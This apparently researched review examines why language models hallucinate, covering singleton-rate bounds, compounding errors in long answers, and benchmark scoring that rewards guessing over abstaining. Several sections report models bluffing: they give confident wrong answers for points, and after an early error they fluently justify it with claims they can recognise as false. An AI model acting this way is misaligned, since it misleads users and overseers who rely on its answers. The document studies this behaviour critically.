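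This estimate works for any distribution. The formula in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a 99% probability that the estimate for 100 million examples is within 0.06 percentage points of the true value.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose that of ten examples, six state Einstein's birthday, two state another person's, and the remaining two each state a birthday that appears only once. Half of the four distinct facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

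Theorem 3 of the Nature paper puts these pieces together. For arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, leaving out training examples that abstain. E<sub>c</sub> is the set of wrong answers to question c, so min|E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. N is the number of training examples, and δ is the calibration term, now computed for answers to questions.

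With 100 million training examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per birthday, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is about 145.5 divided by 10,000, or 1.46 percentage points. Subtracting both terms from 20% means that at least about 18%, minus δ, of the model's responses to such questions will be wrong dates. With one million examples, the same calculation gives 7.7%, and with 10,000 it gives no useful lower bound, because the third term alone is 90 percentage points.

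The bound can't be much higher, because the supplement also describes a calibrated model that errs on no more than about 20.1% of questions in the same example. This model memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution, and otherwise picks a date at random.

That construction also shows why adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model abstains as often as the writers do, and writers abstain when they don't know a fact. The author of an obituary knows the birthday and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a birthday even when it doesn't know the right one.

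By contrast, nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is about zero and the bound gives no minimum error rate. Base models have no statistical reason to get capitals wrong, and language models rarely do. The same is true of spelling and grammar, where a model can learn a pattern from other examples.

The 18% figure applies when questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that error rates may be even higher when the proportions differ. Error rates could also be lower if users mostly ask about famous people. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some features of real text, such as several facts appearing in one document, might reduce the minimum error rate.

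Their original proof also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They allow some departure from this, but the bound weakens as facts become more predictable. For example, if somebody eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of equal likelihood for a limited set of plausible candidates.

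### Errors with other causes

In ten trials in 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Answering correctly requires no rare fact, since anyone who can spell the word can count its letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model, meaning one whose internal representation does not suit the task. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as four tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training data, R1 avoided the error by using that data better.

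The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s show how such an error can be unavoidable for one type of model and easy for another to avoid. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, that both stop after "completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Since the last two words are "out of" in both cases, the model must treat the sentences alike, and it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that can look back to the start of the sentence can tell which ending is right.

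Other errors arise because the computation is too hard. If a user asks a model to decrypt a securely encrypted message, no feasible amount of computing will recover the original text, though "I don't know" is still a valid answer.

Invented references are harder to explain. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a book or article usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other works' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to make models invent them. Yet invented references have been among the most prominent hallucinations. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three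 titles were wrong, and the correct year was 2001.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum amount of error. But it means that one-off facts are probably not the main cause of invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, since a network must store references along with everything else it learns. The Nature paper notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, larger or better-designed models should invent fewer references, and letting a model consult such a database should help even if the database adds no new information.

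### Tests on small models

Outsiders cannot easily count the singletons in a commercial model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small models and controlled the data. Their simplest models learned from 10,000 entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. Some datasets repeated many entries, while others consisted almost entirely of singletons. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

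The false share rose only half as fast as the singleton rate, but this is compatible with the theory because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Such a model can correctly name a film's director and then add the genre of a different film by the same person. Like the trigram's error, this comes from a poor model, and the experiment doesn't fully separate it from the effect of missing facts. Miao and Kearns report that models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less but showed the same relationship.

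They also fine-tuned (further trained) four models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on made-up biographies. These models are transformers, but tiny and old by current standards. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with lower rates learned faster and hallucinated less.

In a further experiment, they deliberately disturbed the calibration of the smallest T5 model. They held the singleton rate at about 28% and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. The share of false statements in freely generated text fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the change, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

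This supports the idea that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated, but the effect varied. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while late repetition increased it. The theory does not predict this reversal, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate without necessarily lowering the actual rate.

Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not test the inequality, because the strength of the relationship varied from model to model. Their results therefore support the direction of the effect the bound predicts more than its size. Their study is also not fully independent of Kalai and Vempala, because the published version thanks them for discussions and lists reviewers whose initials and employers match theirs.

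### Breadth against consistency

A separate line of theory leads to a similar conclusion without counting rare facts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a generator that is given valid strings from an unknown "language", meaning any set of strings, and must produce new strings from the same set. It is given no examples marked as invalid and receives no feedback on its mistakes. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, recount that under such conditions no method can always identify the language the examples come from. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can still eventually produce only valid new strings.

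Doing so can reduce its breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the valid set is either all even numbers or all multiples of four. Outputting 16 is safe in both cases. Outputting 6 risks an error, but if the set is all even numbers, a generator that avoids numbers like 6 misses half of it. With only these two candidates, the generator could keep to multiples of four until it saw an example such as 10, and it would eventually settle on the right set. The impossibility results, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to Kleinberg and Mullainathan and to Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), concern families of languages so rich that no strategy of this kind works for every language in the family. They are the basis for the claim that wide coverage forces errors.

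These results assume a demanding standard of breadth and no feedback on whether outputs are valid. A chatbot that never states obscure birthdays lacks breadth in this sense but may still be very useful. Pretraining gives no such feedback, but post-training does. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of an algorithm that can query a judge about whether an output is valid. The algorithm learns to minimise hallucination from a reasonable amount of data, but not in a reasonable amount of computing time.

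Das and Srivastava keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They show that, under these assumptions, nearly all the probability a model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones, even if the model is not calibrated. Spreading the probability widely puts most of it on falsehoods because they are so numerous, and concentrating it on a few statements doesn't help because those are probably false too. For example, if at most one unseen statement in a million is true, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's unseen output is false.

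In this setting, a model can therefore avoid hallucination only by never going beyond its training data. But the assumption of equal likelihood already excludes sound inference. In Das and Srivastava's terms, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it follows logically from two articles. They also suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while a model continues to produce new statements.

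### From base models to finished ones

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Theorem 1 holds for every language model, finished or not, so their argument depends on δ. In the birthday example, a model that answered every question it had seen and abstained on the rest would make no errors, but its δ would be at least about 18%. Pretraining discourages a δ that large, but post-training can produce one by rewarding abstention.

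A model can lose this kind of calibration without becoming less trustworthy. δ compares the model's output with what people write, whereas users care whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model can meet that standard even if it abstains much more often than its training text does. GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is closer to what users care about, did get worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala present this decline as a tradeoff for less hallucination, but their theorem does not require that tradeoff.

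Even with a large δ, a model gains from abstaining only if it abstains on the right questions. A model that answered "1 January" to every question about a birthday would have a δ close to 1 and would nearly always be wrong. The memorising model in the supplement can look up whether it has seen an answer, but a neural network has no such list, and the theorems don't establish how well it can choose when to abstain without one. Developers have methods for teaching abstention, though the Nature paper argues that common ways of scoring models discourage it.

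The statistical argument therefore allows for a finished model that doesn't hallucinate on one-off facts. Das and Srivastava's result does too, since a model that abstains on unseen facts asserts nothing beyond its training data. But the statistical argument doesn't show that developers can build such a model that also answers most of the questions it could get right.

### What more data can change

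If the stock of facts were fixed and developers kept collecting text about them, every fact would eventually appear more than once and the singleton rate would approach zero, though perhaps very slowly. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many datasets a constant fraction of the distinct items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. The singleton rate can still fall in such datasets, because its denominator also counts repetitions. But if the number of distinct facts grew in proportion to N<sup>0.9</sup>, ten times as much data would cut the rate by only about a fifth.

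The number of facts also keeps growing, as people are born, councils publish minutes and newspapers print obituaries. If new text contains one-off facts in the same proportion as old text, the singleton rate will not fall. More data still helps with particular facts, because a fact that appears in only one article today may appear in a dozen places next year.

Copying existing documents lowers the number of facts that appear only once in the training data (singletons), but it gives the model no new facts. The theorem doesn't cover such a dataset, because it requires independent examples. Repetition helped in some of Miao and Kearns's experiments because it changed how the models distributed their probability. They counted singletons before adding the copies, so the copies didn't change that count. They question the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data, because it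 turns some repeated facts into singletons.

Das and Srivastava prove that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination if a model continues to generate statements absent from its training data and nothing in that data indicates which of them are true. More data can still reduce how often the model generates such statements, because the training data will then include some of them. But some facts, such as some people's birthdays, are never published, so neither a larger training set nor a web search will supply them. A model can avoid guessing these facts only by abstaining.

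## Whether one error leads to the next in a long answer

A model that lacks a fact can get an answer wrong even when the answer is a single date. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta at the time, has argued that long answers carry a further risk because language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time, and each token is another chance to go wrong.

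### LeCun's formula

A slide in LeCun's lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) gives the argument. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

For 1,000 tokens, this probability is about 37% if e = 0.001 and about 90% if e = 0.0001. For any fixed e above zero, it approaches zero as answers get longer. LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that nobody can fix them "without a major redesign". He wants systems that search for a good answer in an abstract form before turning it into text.

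The probability of a correct answer halves about every 0.69/e tokens, or roughly 700 tokens at the higher error rate and 7,000 at the lower one. If developers cut e by a factor of ten, answers can be ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. The formula therefore rules out endless error-free text, but it doesn't show that e can't fall far enough to make answers of ordinary length reliable.

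### Its three premises

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun concedes in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that independence is "a very strong assumption". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he stated the assumption in his September 2025 slides but kept the conclusion.

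Within one answer, variation in the error rate between tokens has little effect on the chance that the whole answer is correct. Suppose that 20 tokens out of 1,000, such as those in names and dates, each have a 1% chance of error and the rest have none. The answer is correct with probability 82%, almost the same as if every token had the average error rate of 0.02%. Variation between questions matters more. If half of all questions have no risk of error and the other half have a 0.2% risk per token, the average is 0.1%, but 57% of thousand-token answers are correct, compared with 37% if every question had the average risk.

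Whether dependence between errors makes things worse depends on what one counts. For a given total number of errors, clustering leaves more answers free of error but makes the faulty ones worse. If ten errors all fall in one answer instead of being spread over ten, for example, nine of the answers are free of error and the other has ten errors.

Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as a correct answer. A biography that must contain no false statement is incorrect after one false sentence, but if only the final result of a calculation matters, the model can still find and correct a mistake it has written down. A participant in the forum debate *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes this objection, pointing out that a model's chance of being wrong can go down as it writes out more reasoning.

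Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and a chance r of getting back on track at each step. As the answer gets longer, the probability of being on track levels off at r/(e + r), which is about 91% when e = 0.001 and r = 0.01. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits language models paired with a verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, but reports no results.

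LeCun also has an argument that doesn't depend on the formula. When Fridman suggested that training pulls models towards the truth, LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining prompts are too varied to cover. A participant in the forum debate made a similar argument about long answers. They argued that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human text, its output becomes exponentially less typical of human writing as it gets longer, so the model has to continue text unlike anything in its training data. Another participant objected that untypical text need not be false or incoherent.

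The same debate produced a prediction that models should recover more easily from grammatical slips than from scientific mistakes. The internet is full of grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so a model can learn to carry on after one. Scientists seldom publish their false starts, so pretraining offers fewer examples of recovery from a scientific mistake. Reinforcement learning may fill some of that gap, because the model then trains on its own answers, including faulty ones.

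### Snowballing and model size

Experiments on this go back at least to *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023). According to Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), that paper described models that commit to a wrong answer early and then fluently justify it with claims that the same models can recognise as false in isolation. For example, a model that first answers that a number isn't prime may then invent factors for it. Lack of knowledge can't be the only cause, since the model can reject the invented claim when it is presented alone.

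Chakrabarti's own study tries to separate missing knowledge from a decline in accuracy during the answer. Eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, without a separate reasoning stage, wrote biographies, answers on a wide range of topics, and descriptions of things that people had asked chatbots about. On the first two tasks, Anthropic's Claude split each response into individual claims and searched the web for support. On the third, it compared the claims with a fixed set of web pages. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to the share of unsupported claims at each point in a response. He treats the share at the start as the knowledge gap and the relative rise from start to end as degradation.

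The table shows his results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, the benchmark of wide-ranging questions. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported claims at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
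| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model in the table has the lowest share of unsupported claims at both the start and the end, yet Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. His headline figures, both from the biographies, are a knowledge gap up to 7 times smaller and degradation up to 39 times greater. In percentage points, the rise from start to end stops growing with model size after 4 billion parameters. The relative rise is large for big models partly because they start from a low rate. The smallest model had almost no room to get worse on biographies, because 97% of its claims were unsupported at the start.

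The decline is well supported, since it was statistically significant in 20 of the 22 combinations of model and task for the biographies and LongFact++. Its cause is less certain. Writers tend to put the best-known facts first, and if models do the same, later claims would be harder to get right even if earlier errors had no effect on them. Chakrabarti's statistical model accounts for some responses being harder than others, but not for facts becoming more obscure as a response goes on.

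He also counted how often one unsupported claim follows another. Across all responses from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a claim was unsupported 23% of the time after a supported claim and 65% of the time after an unsupported one. A process with these two rates gets about 40% of claims wrong in the long run and produces ten supported claims in a row about 6% of the time. Independent errors at the same overall rate would produce such a run only 0.6% of the time, so assuming independence greatly underestimates the chance of a long run of supported claims.

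Obscure topics explain some of this clustering. To reduce their effect, Chakrabarti looked only at responses containing both supported and unsupported claims. In these, an unsupported claim made another 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the chance that a supported claim followed an unsupported one also rose, from 20% in the smallest model to 50% in the larger one. This contradicts the premise that models do not recover after an error, although a true sentence does not correct the false one before it.

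### Reducing errors without retraining

Chakrabarti's explanation compares each model with a larger one, usually from the same family. For a candidate token x, he defines

δ(x) = log p(x) − log o(x)

where p(x) is the smaller model's probability for the token and o(x) is the larger model's. He splits the disagreement into the average of δ, which stands for missing knowledge, and its variance, which he calls risk. A small average can hide strong disagreement over a few candidates. If the software happens to pick one of those, the token becomes part of the text that the model must continue.

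In the Qwen3 models, the spread of δ jumps at the first unsupported claim and takes three to five tokens to lose half of that increase, while the model's own uncertainty loses half of its increase within one token. Three to five tokens is still shorter than most sentences, and the spread then settles within about 10% of its earlier level, so this measurement alone does not explain a decline over a whole response.

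The experiment behind the figure of 35–74% tests the explanation more directly. The larger model runs alongside the smaller one. When the larger model favours a token that the smaller one underrates by an unusual margin, the procedure replaces the smaller model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average of δ. The squared term lowers the probability of tokens on which the disagreement is far from average, λ sets how strongly it does so, and ν keeps the average unchanged. The smaller model's parameters stay the same.

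The change reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response for all six models tested. The smallest relative reduction was for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, from 61% to 39%, and the largest was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 46% to 12%. Responses stayed about the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, which suggests that the gain did not come from simply disturbing the text.

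The size of the effect is uncertain because the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 results rest on only 20 to 23 responses per model, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. He calls the outcome a "ceiling" on what such a method could achieve.

A follow-up test changed the probabilities only between one unsupported claim and the next. This change prevented 21–60% of the second errors, but the result is weaker evidence for compounding because Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim had been unsupported. A fresh attempt would have fixed some of them even without the change. In his earlier counts, the claim after an unsupported one was supported 40% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 50% for the 8-billion one. These rates are close to the improvements he reports for the two models.

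These results support part of LeCun's view, because they suggest that some false claims come from the way a model generates text and not only from gaps in its knowledge. They count against his claim that only a major redesign can help, since the models still wrote one token at a time. Knowledge was "fixed" only in the sense that the average disagreement stayed the same, because a better-informed model determined when to intervene and which tokens to make less likely. The strongest available model has no better-informed model to guide it, and Chakrabarti has not shown that a version without one would work.

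### Reasoning from a false premise

*PHRBench* (2026) tests how models respond when their context already contains a false statement. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each has one version with a true statement added and several with a false one. One question is which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, with the false statement that more branching raises the boiling point.

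All 18 models did worse with the false statements than with the true ones, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Within several families, the loss was greater for larger models. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 2.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model to 10.8 for the 235-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, lost 16.9 points. *PHRBench* calls this a "strong-model trap", but stronger models also have more correct answers to lose. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the loss doubled from 4 to 8 points between the smallest and largest models, yet both lost about 16% of their correct answers. In Qwen3, the share of correct answers lost did rise with model size, from 5% to 19%.

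Larger models also corrected the false statement more often. The correction rate rose from 8% to 26% of responses across the Qwen2.5 family and reached 39% for the largest Qwen3 model. That Qwen3 model both corrected the statement and answered the question correctly in 25% of its responses, while 11 of the 18 models did both in less than 10%. GPT-5.2 corrected the statement in only 4% of its responses, so general ability doesn't guarantee correction. Its visible responses averaged about 45 tokens, which left little room for a correction.

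The type of false statement also mattered. Models kept about 98% of their accuracy when the false statement invoked an outdated theory such as the ether, and lost the most when it misdescribed the problem. But all these statements came from the prompt, and a model may treat a user's premise differently from its own earlier mistake. The benchmark therefore measures how well models handle bad input more directly than how their own errors compound.

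### Checking and long tasks

A model recovers more easily when something outside the text exposes the mistake. For example, a proof checker can reject an invalid step, and the model can then try another. LeCun himself describes a system that generates many candidate answers and selects the best. He objects that this wastes computation, but that objection doesn't show that the system must fail.

Long tasks test the formula in practice because they give errors many chances to accumulate. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes. For GPT-5 the figure was 214 minutes, though a later correction by METR lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. If failures followed LeCun's formula, their rate per minute of work would have fallen roughly fiftyfold between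 the two models. These figures show that e is not a fixed property of autoregressive models, but not whether the newer model makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

Success on such tasks does not carry over directly to factual writing, because a model gets an error message when a program crashes but not when it writes a false date in a biography.

### Where compounding stops explaining

One error leading to another helps explain why false claims come in groups. A model that invents a book may naturally go on to give it a publisher and a year. In HalluHard, a benchmark of longer conversations, models also repeated wrong references in later turns.

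Compounding can't explain the first error in an answer. A model can get a birthday wrong without making an earlier mistake, and the singleton bound applies to one-line answers as well as long ones. Even if compounding caused the whole rise in errors within Chakrabarti's LongFact++ responses, about half of the unsupported claims from the largest Qwen3 model would remain. Asking for each fact in a separate conversation would keep one error from affecting the next answer, but the model would still have to answer or abstain on facts it never learned.

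## How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain on facts it never learned, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this because most tests of language models give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A model therefore scores higher on average if it guesses. They argue that this is why post-training hasn't got rid of the false answers that base models produce.

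### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 of them and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it will get about 10 of the 40 right, so its accuracy will be about 70%. If it abstains on all 40, its accuracy will be 60%. The model therefore ranks higher if it guesses, even though guessing adds about 30 false answers.

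If graders deduct a point for each wrong answer, the ranking reverses. The guessing model scores 70 − 30 = 40, and the cautious model still scores 60.

More generally, let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to score p − L(1 − p) by answering. This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The table gives this threshold for four penalties, with the scores of the two models in the example.

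| Penalty L | Answer only if more than this sure | Guessing model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model gets its best expected score by answering, however unlikely it is to be right. Whatever information the model has, at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, while abstaining always scores zero.

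A small penalty for wrong answers may not discourage guessing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, gives 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. With these penalties, a guess gains points on average if its chance of being right is above 11%, 20% and 33% respectively, so a model with a 25% chance should still guess under the first two.

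A tester can reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scoring for L = 3. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests such rules on open models, points out that the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly printed a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. That penalty gives a threshold of 67%.

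No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the number of people a lift can carry. Testers have long penalised errors, but in tests of language models they usually applied the penalty afterwards, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule along with the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as a student does in exams with different marking schemes.

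### What popular tests reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how common accuracy-only scoring was in ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) featured on four influential model rankings. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems on which a faulty repair and an admission of failure both score zero.

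The exception was WildBench, where another language model rates responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that an abstention could score lower than a partly false answer. They add that automatic graders sometimes accept long but wrong answers, which also rewards bluffing.

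Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports a calibration error, based on the confidence the model gives for each answer. This doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly and gives each answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The survey is small, and Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards for their influence. One of these, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. HELM, the project behind another leaderboard, has hundreds of other tests, and "I don't know" is the correct answer in some of them. The ten benchmarks also differ in how much they encourage false statements of fact. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, which leaves the model little to abstain from.

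### Two models that change places

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how far accuracy and error rates can diverge. Kalai and colleagues tested OpenAI's older o4-mini and newer GPT-5-mini on it. They asked the questions alone, then again with an instruction to guess because abstentions would count as wrong. The net scores below are calculated from their figures, and all columns are percentages of all questions.

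| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy on the plain questions therefore came from abstaining, not from being less able to answer them.

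Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised the share of questions it answered by about 62 percentage points, but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points. This suggests that about 9% of its extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. But even without the instruction, its net score was below zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

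### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether the scoring rule affects which methods a developer would adopt. In February 2026, they ran SimpleQA on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The notes published with their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice and judges whether its answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" otherwise.

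Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Plain question, L = 0 | Plain question, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
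| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of questions each model got wrong. For GPT-5, the check cut this share from about 44% to 14% but lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.5, it cut the share from about 30% to 20% but lowered accuracy by 3 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check in both cases.

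When a wrong answer loses a point, the check helps whether or not the question states the rule, so most of the improvement comes from the penalty itself. Without the check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at L = 0 from 37% to 46%, because the model had been abstaining on about a third of the plain questions.

The gains of one or two percentage points at L = 0 under the open rubric came from a different procedure. Abstaining can't raise accuracy, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The result shows that a developer who knows the scoring rule can use two answers to reduce errors in one setting and to guess better in another.

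At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they were given the rule. At L = 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although it was told to abstain when less than 75% sure. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Alternatively, a model may estimate its own chances reasonably well but fail to apply the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* asks a model that has just answered how likely its answer is to be correct, which could help distinguish these explanations.

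### Whether leaderboards shape models that much

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule favours, but not that scoring rules caused the models to guess. Testing that would require training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results, but Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompts, the procedure and the scoring. Their causal argument depends on developers using benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms throughout a model's development. As evidence, they note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the ten benchmarks.

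Some further evidence for the premise comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, which reports that Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking, two Chinese models that do well on other benchmarks, did badly on HalluHard. The article suggests that their developers may have optimised them for benchmark scores, but the models may instead know less about HalluHard's subjects. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said on a podcast quoted by the company's publication IBM Think that reinforcement learning itself rewards guessing and penalises abstention. If he is right, developers could change that reward without waiting for leaderboards to change.

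OpenAI's models are evidence against a strong version of the premise. The company released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than its predecessor. In *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, Storchan reports that GPT-5 scored 51% on the related SimpleQA Verified test, while the later GPT-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.4 scored 45%. Over the same period, OpenAI's scores on a software benchmark rose from 41.8% for GPT-5 to 57.7% for GPT-5.2. He attributes the lower factual scores to OpenAI's growing reliance on web search, which makes memorised facts less important. OpenAI evidently isn't optimising for SimpleQA, though it may still be optimising for other benchmarks.

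Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Most of the benchmarks they surveyed gave no credit for abstaining, so developers must have had other reasons to reduce errors, such as complaints from users.

Like leaderboards, human raters create pressure to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the raters whose judgements guide reinforcement learning often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the program trained to imitate their ratings learns the same bias. Changing how public benchmarks are scored would not remove this bias.

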